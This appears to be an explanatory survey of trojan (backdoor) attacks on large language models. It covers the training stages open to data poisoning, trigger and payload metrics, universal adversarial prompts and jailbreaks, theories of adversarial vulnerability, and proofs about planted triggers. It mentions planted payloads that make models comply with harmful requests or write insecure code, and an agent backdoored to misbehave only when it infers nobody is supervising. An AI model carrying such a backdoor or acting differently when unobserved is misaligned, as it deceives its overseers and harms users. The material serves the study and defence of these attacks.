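# Trojan attacks on large language models and their relation to adversarial vulnerability

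## What a trojan in a language model is and how it differs from an adversarial prompt

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. In such a model, the trigger might be an odd phrase, and the payload might be gibberish or an answer to a request that the model would normally refuse. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its developer intended, so ordinary testing tends to miss the trojan.

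An attacker can also make a language model misbehave without tampering with it, by searching after training for an input that causes the failure. Such an input is called adversarial, and when it is text, it is usually called an adversarial prompt. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Trojan attacks and adversarial prompts both use input text to trigger bad behaviour, but a trojan attack also requires someone to have tampered with the model while it was being built.

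### Building a language model, and where outsiders can reach in

Developers build a language model in stages, with different data at each. They start from a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining they feed it an enormous body of text and adjust the weights $\theta$ to make each token $u_i$ more probable given the $k$ tokens before it. In symbols, they maximise

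$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\theta).$$

The training text often runs to trillions of tokens, much of it from the web (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). Training on it produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Pretraining data is the most exposed part of the process because anyone can publish a web page. An attacker can also target a specific training set. Some are distributed as lists of web addresses, so the attacker can buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Developers filter the data they collect, but NIST warns that poisoned samples may be very difficult to find in a corpus this large.

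Some developers now add a mid-training stage, which typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens of curated text with extra mathematics and code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The next stage is instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers. These datasets are far smaller, and outside contractors often write them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, but that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have for poisoning the web.

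Many models then go through preference tuning. In the standard form, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. A dishonest annotator can introduce a trojan at this stage, but not every model is exposed to this risk. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this part of training, notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the outcome and supply the reward.

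A company that adapts somebody else's model often cannot afford to retrain all the weights, so it trains an adapter instead. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ alone and learns two thin matrices, $A$ of size $d \times r$ and $B$ of size $r \times k$:

$$W' = W + AB.$$

With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries while $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) observes that this saving also helps attackers, because planting a trojan in an adapter takes much less computing power than retraining the whole model. Anyone who installs an adapter or a whole model from a stranger also installs any trojan its trainer planted in it.

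After a model is released, most outsiders can no longer change its weights, but they can still write its input, either as users or by altering a web page or document that the model will read. Adversarial prompts are attacks made through the input at this stage. NIST attributes many of the resulting problems to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

### The parts of a trojan, with numbers

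Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on 40,000 example conversations to answer customers' questions. A dishonest contractor alters 200 of them, adding the phrase "winter garden" to the customer's message and replacing the good answer with gibberish. The altered conversations are the poisoned samples, so the poison count is 200 and the poison fraction is 0.5%.

After training, a tester who knows the trigger phrase, "winter garden", tries three batches of 1,000 prompts. When the prompts contain the trigger, the model answers 940 with gibberish, an attack success rate of 94%. When they contain no such phrase, it answers 990 normally, a clean accuracy of 99%. When they contain a similar phrase, such as "summer garden", it answers 965 normally, a near-trigger accuracy of 96.5%.

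An attacker wants all three numbers to be high. Clean accuracy determines whether the bank notices a problem in routine testing, and near-trigger accuracy measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger. If near-trigger accuracy had been 30%, any customer asking about a garden loan might have activated the trojan, and the bank would probably have found it within days.

Researchers sometimes use these names for different measures. Souly and colleagues count the share of untriggered outputs that are free of the payload, whereas Zhao and colleagues use clean accuracy to mean the model's performance on its normal task. If planting a trojan made the model worse in general, the model could score well on the first measure and badly on the second. For gibberish payloads, Souly and colleagues replaced the success rate with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is token by token,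 and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. Zhao and colleagues list attacks in which the trigger is a style of writing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes models that misbehave when the prompt indicates a certain year, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that misbehaves only when it infers that nobody is supervising. Payloads also vary. Souly and colleagues planted one that switched the output from English to German and another that made the model comply with harmful requests.

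### The two attacks in symbols

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and $t$ for the output the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ is a number that shrinks as the output gets closer to $t$. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, put both attacks into nearly this notation for image classifiers. An adversarial input is

$$x_* = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{F}_\epsilon(x_0)} \ell(f_{\theta_0}(x),\, t).$$

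The attacker keeps the weights $\theta_0$ fixed, starts from an ordinary input $x_0$, and searches the set $\mathcal{F}_\epsilon(x_0)$ of permitted changes. For images, these are usually changes too small to see. Replacing a word is always visible, so attackers on language models commonly work under a different limit, such as only adding a string at the beginning or end. They often choose $t$ to be a reply that opens by agreeing to the request.

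For a trojan the attacker solves a different problem:

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{F}_\epsilon,\ \theta \in \mathcal{F}_\delta(\theta_0)} \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,\ell(f_\theta(x + r),\, t)\,].$$

The attacker now uses a single trigger $r$, which has to work on average over many inputs (for text, read $x + r$ as "$x$ with the trigger inserted"). The attacker can also change the weights. To keep the tampering covert, the altered model must belong to $\mathcal{F}_\delta(\theta_0)$, the set of models whose outputs on ordinary inputs differ from the clean model's by at most $\delta$ on average. If the attack works, $f_\theta(x + r) = t$ for almost every $x$, while $f_\theta(x)$ stays close to $f_{\theta_0}(x)$.

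Attackers who poison data do not solve this problem themselves. They pick $r$ and $t$ by hand, and the victim's own training run does the rest. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, training on the poisoned dataset amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \ell(f_\theta(x + r),\, t)\,],$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. The first term teaches the normal task and the second teaches the payload. Nothing in the training procedure has malfunctioned: the developer has fitted the data, and some of the data was bad.

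Pang and colleagues then combined the attacks into one expression, in which $\epsilon$ limits changes to the input and $\delta$ limits changes to the model. Setting $\delta = 0$, with a single target input, gives the adversarial attack, while setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives pure poisoning, where the model fails on chosen inputs that nobody has altered. A trojan attack changes both the input and the model, with the same $r$ and the same $t$ for every input. The expression shows how the attackers' goals are related, but not whether a network produces a planted payload through the same internal mechanism as an adversarial error.

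### Universal adversarial prompts

Many adversarial inputs fit one particular case. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for strings that would work on any input to an untampered model:

$$\arg\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,\ell(f_{\theta_0}(r;\, x),\, t)\,].$$

Apart from the limits on $r$, this is the trojan problem with the weights frozen. The search starts with a filler word repeated a few times. It then replaces tokens, using gradients to estimate how each possible swap would change the loss, until the string works across batches of examples.

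Wallace and colleagues found that putting three words in front of a film review cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and ten words cut it to 13%. In a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a single word turned 99.43% of the "follows" cases into "contradicts". A string they found on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. NIST describes later strings of this type that make chat models start to comply with whatever request accompanies them, and that transfer from models with public weights to closed ones.

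A trigger that works on almost every input is therefore not proof of tampering. Someone who plants a trojan can choose the trigger beforehand and make it inconspicuous, whereas Wallace and colleagues had to use the strings their search found, which did not work equally well for every purpose. In the sentence task, the best words against the "contradicts" cases lowered accuracy by only about 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The strings are also often ungrammatical, which makes them easy to catch with simple filters, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes in proposing a search for more natural ones.

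| | Adversarial prompt | Universal adversarial prompt | Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | After training | Before the victim uses the model, and often again at use |
| What the attacker controls | The input | The input, usually with access to the weights of this model or a similar one | Training data, training process or weights, and often the input |
| Reach of one string | Often a single request | Many inputs, unevenly | Almost every input, by design |
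| What the defender can inspect | The prompt and the model, which contains no tampering | The same, with a string that often looks odd | Weights and training data, if available, and triggered inputs as they arrive |

The word "often" in the trojan column departs from NIST, which, writing about predictive models, calls backdoor attacks the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. That requirement seems too strict for language models, because if the trigger is a topic or a date, an innocent user will eventually supply it. Reese and colleagues describe an equivalent for images, in which the attacker uses a naturally occurring trigger, such as a red car, and changes only the labels, not the pictures.

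How much a defender can inspect depends on the threat model, the assumptions about what each party can do. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can rewrite a fixed number of training examples, so the developer has the training data and the weights but doesn't know which examples were changed. A buyer of a finished model has the weights but perhaps not the data. A customer using the model over the internet sees only inputs and outputs, where a planted trigger and a universal adversarial string can look the same.

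Trojans and adversarial examples have been hard to tell apart in practice, even for people with access to the model's weights. Reese and colleagues report on TrojAI, a programme in which a US intelligence research agency had teams compete to detect trojans. Its organisers trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans. When a detector found a patch that made an image classifier fail badly, the patch could be either a planted trigger or an adversarial example, because "behaviorally, the two are very similar". To keep the test meaningful, the organisers had to make their models as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could.

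### From image classifiers to text

Trojans in neural networks date from August 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a network and checks the result only by its accuracy on held-out examples. Acting as the dishonest trainer, they built a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a sticker was present, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The trojan partly survived retraining. After they adapted the network to Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

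*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considered a much weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the victim's model or data and could only add samples to the training set. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 were enough to make a face-recognition system identify people as a chosen target more than 90% of the time when a pattern such as a particular pair of glasses appeared.

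Trojan attacks on text models came later than those on image models. They needed new methods because tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change a token slightly, as they can a pixel. TrojAI's test sets moved from image classifiers in June 2020 to sentiment classifiers in March 2021 and large language models in April 2024. Payloads also expanded from wrong labels to jailbreaks and insecure code.

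It is unclear whether a trojan is the same weakness that adversarial inputs exploit, put there on purpose. Gu and colleagues called adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models" and expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because neural networks normally learn to recognise some property of an input and treat it specially. If they were right, a trojan is an ordinary learned skill that happens to serve an attacker, and a cure for adversarial inputs would not necessarily work on trojans. But Reese and colleagues describe the first backdoors as an intentional counterpart to adversarial examples, and the universal strings show that untampered models already contain something close to triggers. Perhaps planting a trojan only sharpens an existing sensitivity, in which case the theories and defences built for adversarial inputs should also apply to trojans.

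## Theories of adversarial vulnerability and what they predict about trojans

Researchers have been trying to explain adversarial inputs since 2013 and still disagree about the cause. Nobody designed the seven theories below to explain trojans. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, list five of them and call poisoning a "different but related failure mode", but they study how poison lowers a model's general quality, not whether triggers work. To apply the theories to trojans, one has to work out what each implies about four questions:

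1. How does the cost of planting a trojan change as the model and its training data grow?
2. Does adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains on them, also protect against trojans?
3. Should untampered models contain strings that work like planted triggers?
4. How exact does a trigger have to be?

Most of the theories come from work on image classifiers, whose input is a list of pixel values.

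### Local linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too simple. Much of what a network does is multiply inputs by weights and add up the results, so for small changes its output behaves roughly like a weighted sum $w^\top x$. Suppose an attacker adds a change $\eta$ in which no entry is larger than $\epsilon$. Then

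$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top\eta, \qquad \max_\eta\, w^\top\eta = \epsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The attacker reaches the maximum by moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight.

A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes every input by 0.007, which is too little to see, each change adds 0.00007 to the score. Together they add about 10.5, which could easily change the answer. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, the changes would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.03.

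The best evidence for the theory is that an attack based on it works. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step along the signs of the gradient and made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images. Adversarial training cut this to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. The network also misclassified images over a wide range of step sizes, as long as the step was in the right direction.

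Tanay and Griffin (*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, 2016) objected that the original score $w^\top x$ also grows with the number of inputs, so the attacker gains no relative advantage. When they enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which gave more than 50 times as many inputs, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear sum is therefore useful for finding attacks but probably doesn't fully explain why they work.

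### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin offered a different explanation. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, like a thin sheet within that space. A classifier's boundary has to cut the sheet in the right place, but it can do so at almost any angle. If the boundary lies nearly flat against the sheet, a small change can move any image to the wrong side, even though the classifier sorts the unaltered images correctly.

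They calculated how little a lean affects accuracy. Let $v$ be the data's variance in the direction of the lean, divided by its variance in the direction that separates the classes. For normally distributed data, tilting the boundary from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the classification of a share

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan\big(\sqrt{v}\,\tan\theta\big)\Big]_{\theta_1}^{\theta_2}$$

of the data. If $v$ is one millionth, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers.

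One of their experiments resembles data poisoning. They replaced 5% of the images in a simple two-class problem with random noise. A linear classifier that had to fit every training image ended up with a boundary tilted about 87 degrees from the natural one, and barely visible changes to an image could fool it. When they allowed the classifier to get some training images wrong, the tilt was only about 3 degrees. The noise images had therefore created an adversarial vulnerability, although nobody had chosen a trigger or a payload.

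The theory is weakest when extended to deep networks. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but they demonstrated the effect only in linear classifiers.

### Concentration in high dimensions

Adversarial examples can also lie within the region that the data occupies, where the decision boundary's tilt outside that region cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but when they searched along the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

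They proved that this problem affects any model that makes a small but fixed share of errors on these spheres. If a model has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most

$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Leaving out the constant, a model with 99% accuracy has errors within about 0.10 of a typical point in 500 dimensions and within 0.01 in 50,000. This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator. Even a patch that covers 1% of the surface and is centred on a pole has to stretch nearly to the equator, which brings it close to most other points.

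Gilmer and colleagues showed that their theorem explains little about real images. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so it was far more fragile than the geometry required.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial changes exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it satisfies the first condition below, and robustly useful if it also satisfies the second:

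$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and the infimum is the worst case the attacker can cause. A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary data but not under attack.

To test whether such features matter, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photo in a training set until an ordinary classifier misclassified it, for example by classifying a dog as a cat. They labelled that photo "cat", although people would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on the mislabelled photos and tested it on normal ones.

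On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy when Ilyas and colleagues picked the false labels at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. They also tried a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, so that everything visible pointed to the wrong class. The network still reached 43.7%. Meaningless quirks of one classifier could not have taught another network to recognise unaltered photos, so this is strong evidence that overfitting isn't the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built adversarial examples that don't use such predictive features, so these features aren't the only cause.

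In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how meaningful non-robust features are. They made datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them with four methods, three of which learn without labels. On CIFAR-10, robust features preserved at least 79.1% of the accuracy obtained with full images under every method, while non-robust features preserved only 30.7% under the worst method. Li and colleagues compared non-robust features to a backdoor pattern, which can also produce the desired label without being meaningful. This result could matter for language models because pretraining also learns without human labels, but the study did not test next-token prediction.

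### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, linked vulnerability to model size. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy training examples, each with $d$ inputs, more closely than the noise should allow. Let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input changes. Then, for some constant $c$,

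$$L \ge c\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Roughly, a single smooth function fits the noise with probability $e^{-nd/L^2}$, and $p$ parameters provide about $e^{p}$ functions. The model can therefore fit the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, about 60,000 parameters might be enough to fit the labels, but the output would have to be about 28 times steeper than a smooth model's. A smooth fit would take about 47 million parameters.

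The law is proved, so the main doubts concern its assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function barely varies over most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) showed that for data in general, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later proofs have extended the law to the losses used in classification. The law shows that a small model cannot be smooth, but it doesn't show that training will make a large one smooth. It also applies only to models that fit their data almost perfectly. Even a language model with a trillion parameters, if trained on ten trillion tokens, has to make about ten training predictions per parameter, so it probably doesn't fit most of its pretraining text that closely. The law may be more relevant to fine-tuning on small datasets.

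### Superposition

The theory of superposition concerns the way a network stores information. A layer with $d$ neurons has room for only $d$ features if each needs a direction perpendicular to all the others. It can store many more if the directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that compress a list of features $x$ and then reconstruct it. Before the final threshold, the network's reading of feature $i$ is

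$$\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction assigned to feature $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant that can cancel small amounts of interference. An attacker can exploit the sum in the middle. If 500 other features each overlap with the target by 0.04, changing each of them by 0.1 adds 2 to the reading, as if the target feature were present at twice its normal strength. This is the sum from the linear theory again, but with a reason for the small weights to exist.

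Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attack, and that vulnerability tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reported that adversarial training in turn reduced superposition in toy models and in a standard image classifier. The theory is hard to test properly in a large model because nobody has a complete list of the model's features, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly.

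### Exponential misalignment

The newest of the theories compares the set of inputs that a network recognises as a cat with the set that people do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of random noise and adjusted each one until a network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a class. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled, using

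$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along direction $j$. The result equals the total number of directions if the images vary equally in all of them, and 1 if they vary in only one.

The images that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier assigned to each class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photos of a class filled about 10. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts exponentially more images than a person would. In a simplified model where the accepted region is an ellipsoid with $d$ of the $D$ dimensions, the squared distance from a random point to the region is about $(D-d)/6$, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. Salvatore and colleagues calculated that this squared distance falls from about 500 to 50 as $d$ rises from a few dimensions to all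 $D$.

Among the 18 networks compared, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes. Even the most robust networks' classes still filled about 250 dimensions, although a few contained recognisable dogs and horses. This correlation may be partly circular. Each sample begins as noise, so if a tiny adjustment is enough to make a fragile network classify it as a cat, its samples remain almost pure noise and fill nearly every dimension. High dimension might then be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause. Training networks specifically to lower the dimension would be a better test, but none of the 18 had been trained that way.

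### When the input is text

For images, "small change" usually means that no pixel's value changes by more than a set amount. Text has no equivalent rule. Replacing "now" with "not" changes one letter and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a paraphrase can change every word but keep the meaning. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the standard definition of an adversarial example requires only that an attacker design the input to cause a mistake, not that the change be imperceptible. That definition works for text, provided people can agree on the right answer.

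Discrete tokens also limit what an attacker can do. A language model converts each token into a vector, and the theories about distance can apply to the space of these vectors. But an attacker who writes text can only use the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary. Adding the ideal change $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to one token's vector will almost never produce another token's vector, which is why Wallace and colleagues had to swap whole tokens. The search space is also very large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens.

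The theories differ in how well they carry over to text. Concentration and the law of robustness depend on a measure of distance, so they apply much less well when there is no clear way to tell which strings are close. The definition of non-robust features requires only a set of permitted changes, such as inserting any ten tokens. Superposition occurs inside the model, where text is represented as continuous vectors. Salvatore and colleagues tested only images, but they think it likely that exponentially many gibberish sequences lead a language model to predict any given next token.

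Adversarial images are puzzling because the network responds differently to two nearly identical inputs. A planted phrase such as "winter garden" is usually a visible change to the text, so it isn't surprising that a language model responds to it differently than to other phrases. Theories that mainly explain why tiny changes matter may therefore explain little about trojans in text.

### Predictions about trojans

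In the table, "stated" marks claims that the theorists make about adversarial inputs. The unmarked entries are all inferences, and so is any application of the stated claims to trojans.

| Theory | Cost of planting | Adversarial training | Equivalent triggers in untampered models | Exactness of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity | Smaller weight changes in wider models; nothing about poison count | Helps (stated), if the search covers the trigger | Yes, one direction works on many inputs (stated) | Loose |
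| Boundary tilting | Roughly constant poison count | Helps, if the search covers the trigger | Yes, where the model has overfitted | Loose along the tilted direction |
| Concentration | Nothing | Helps only if it reduces ordinary errors (stated, for spheres) | Errors near most inputs, but no shared trigger | Nothing |
| Non-robust features | Signal weakens as the poison fraction falls | Helps (stated), if the search covers the trigger; otherwise may backfire | Yes, and different models share them (stated) | As exact as the training data requires |
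| Law of robustness | Larger models can fit poison more smoothly | Nothing | Steep places in small models, but not necessarily triggers | Looser in smoother models |
| Superposition | Cheaper in wider models | Removes accidental triggers more than planted ones | Yes, from many overlapping features | Fairly exact, if a threshold removes small overlaps |
| Exponential misalignment | Nothing | Removes accidental triggers more than planted ones | Yes, in huge numbers (stated as likely for text) | Nothing |

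The theories disagree most clearly about how adding clean data affects the difficulty of planting a trojan. Suppose a share $q$ of the training examples contains the trigger and always has the label $+1$, while the other examples are evenly split between $+1$ and $-1$. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the trigger's usefulness is then $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. For a dataset with 200 poisoned examples out of 40,000, it is 0.07. If the dataset grows to 4 million examples and the attacker still controls only 200, it falls to 0.007. To keep usefulness constant, the attacker has to poison a constant fraction of the data. But the theory doesn't specify how low usefulness can fall before the model stops learning the trigger.

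Boundary tilting suggests that a constant number of poisoned samples could be enough to implant a trojan, regardless of the size of the dataset. Tanay and Griffin noticed that their classifiers' boundaries never tilted along directions in which the data did not vary at all, because doing so would not improve the fit. A rare trigger is such a direction until poisoned samples make it useful for fitting the data, and adding clean data without the trigger doesn't make it less useful. Regularisation complicates this prediction, since a penalty on large weights could outweigh the effect of a few samples in a huge dataset.

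Three of the theories suggest that larger models are easier to poison. If a trigger changes every neuron in a layer by a similar amount, doubling the layer's width halves the change each weight needs to produce the same effect. Under superposition, random directions in a layer of width $d$ have an average squared overlap of $1/d$, so adding a rare feature disturbs a wider layer less. The law of robustness implies that a model with more parameters can fit poisoned samples without becoming steeper elsewhere. These theories don't show that the number of poisoned samples needed must fall as models grow, because having room for a trojan doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

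Whether adversarial training weakens a trojan should depend mainly on which input changes it searches through. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, adversarial training stops a model from relying on features that the permitted changes $\Delta$ can reverse. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) similarly conjectures that it removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions in which the data varies little. If the search inserts the trigger and the developer supplies the correct answer, training should weaken the trojan. If $\Delta$ contains only tiny pixel changes and the trigger is a large sticker, the sticker counts as a robust feature, and training may push the model to rely on it more. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments as finding that robustness to some adversarial attacks may make models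 more vulnerable to backdoors.

Superposition and exponential misalignment also suggest that adversarial training would have a limited benefit. It might reduce the overlap between features, or shrink the set of inputs that produce a given output, and so remove many accidental triggers. But the poisoned samples label the payload as the correct response to the planted trigger, so if the search for adversarial inputs never finds that trigger, nothing trains the model to unlearn that response.

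Most of the theories predict that untampered models have triggers, but they differ on whether a single string should work for many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial changes to carry over between inputs because the direction of a change matters more than the input it is applied to. Ilyas and colleagues expected them to carry over between models, since models trained on similar data learn similar features. Both ideas fit the universal strings that Wallace and colleagues found. The concentration theorem guarantees only that a typical input has some error nearby, and reaching it could require a different change for each input. No theory guarantees that an untampered model has a trigger for every payload. There is much more reason to expect a string that makes a model produce one wrong word than one that makes it write a particular piece of insecure code.

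Gilmer and colleagues also concluded that nothing about the adversarial errors on their spheres hints at tampering. If this were true of language models, a defender who found a string that caused bad behaviour could not tell from the string alone whether someone had planted it. But their theorem concerns errors on ordinary data, and a trojan whose trigger never occurs naturally adds no such errors, so the theorem implies nothing about planted triggers.

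How exactly a trojan responds to its trigger may be the best way to tell whether trojans work like adversarial inputs. If the model responds linearly, any phrase whose vector points partly in the trigger's direction should partly activate the payload, so near-trigger accuracy should be poor. The law of robustness gives a similar limit. If "winter garden" and "summer garden" are a distance $s$ apart inside the model, and the payload's score has to fall from 1 to 0 between them, the Lipschitz constant must be at least $1/s$, so a very smooth model could not separate phrases that are very close together.

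Superposition allows a more precise trigger, because a threshold can ignore small overlaps and respond only to the full phrase. Under the theory of non-robust features, the trigger's precision depends on the training data. If the clean examples include many mentions of other gardens with normal answers, training favors learning the whole phrase. If they don't, "garden" alone predicts the payload just as well. A trojan that fires on its exact trigger and ignores close variants would therefore be hard to explain by linearity alone, and would look more like an ordinary rule learned from the data.

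## Mathematical results on planted triggers

The theories of adversarial inputs do not settle whether an attacker must poison a constant fraction of the training data or only a constant number of samples. Several groups have since proved results about trojans themselves, mostly for classifiers much simpler than a language model. These results show when a trojan is possible, how much poisoned data is enough in some simple cases, and why a defender cannot always find the trigger.

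### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out what makes a trojan possible. They consider a classifier with two labels and an attacker who poisons the training data by taking examples of one class, adding a trigger, and giving them the other class's label. The learner then chooses a function that makes the fewest training errors from the set $\mathcal{H}$ of functions that the model can compute.

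Whether the attack can work depends on the memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of extra rules the model can learn without changing its behaviour on ordinary data. Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of ordinary inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_i = \pm 1$, some function $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

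$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)] = 1.$$

Suppose each input consists of three numbers, the third of which is always 0 in ordinary data. The correct label is the sign of the first number, whose absolute value is between 1 and 5. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0, 0) gets every label right. So does one with weights (1, 0, 10), because the third weight always multiplies zero. Suppose a trigger adds 1 to the third number. The input (−4, 2, 0) scores −4 under both sets of weights, but with the trigger it becomes (−4, 2, 1), which scores +6 under the weights (1, 0, 10). With these weights, the trigger flips the predicted label of every input whose first number is negative, and accuracy on ordinary data is still 100%.

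More generally, if the data lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least $d - s$. In the example, $d - s$ is 1. With 100 inputs and data in a two-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be at least 98, so the attacker could plant 98 triggers at once, each with its own label. The attacker exploits the same freedom that lets a boundary tilt in Tanay and Griffin's theory.

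The attacker doesn't always need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any small subspace. Manoj and Blum proved that a random trigger works with probability $1-\delta$ once $d$ exceeds a constant times $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin, the distance from the correct boundary to the nearest data.

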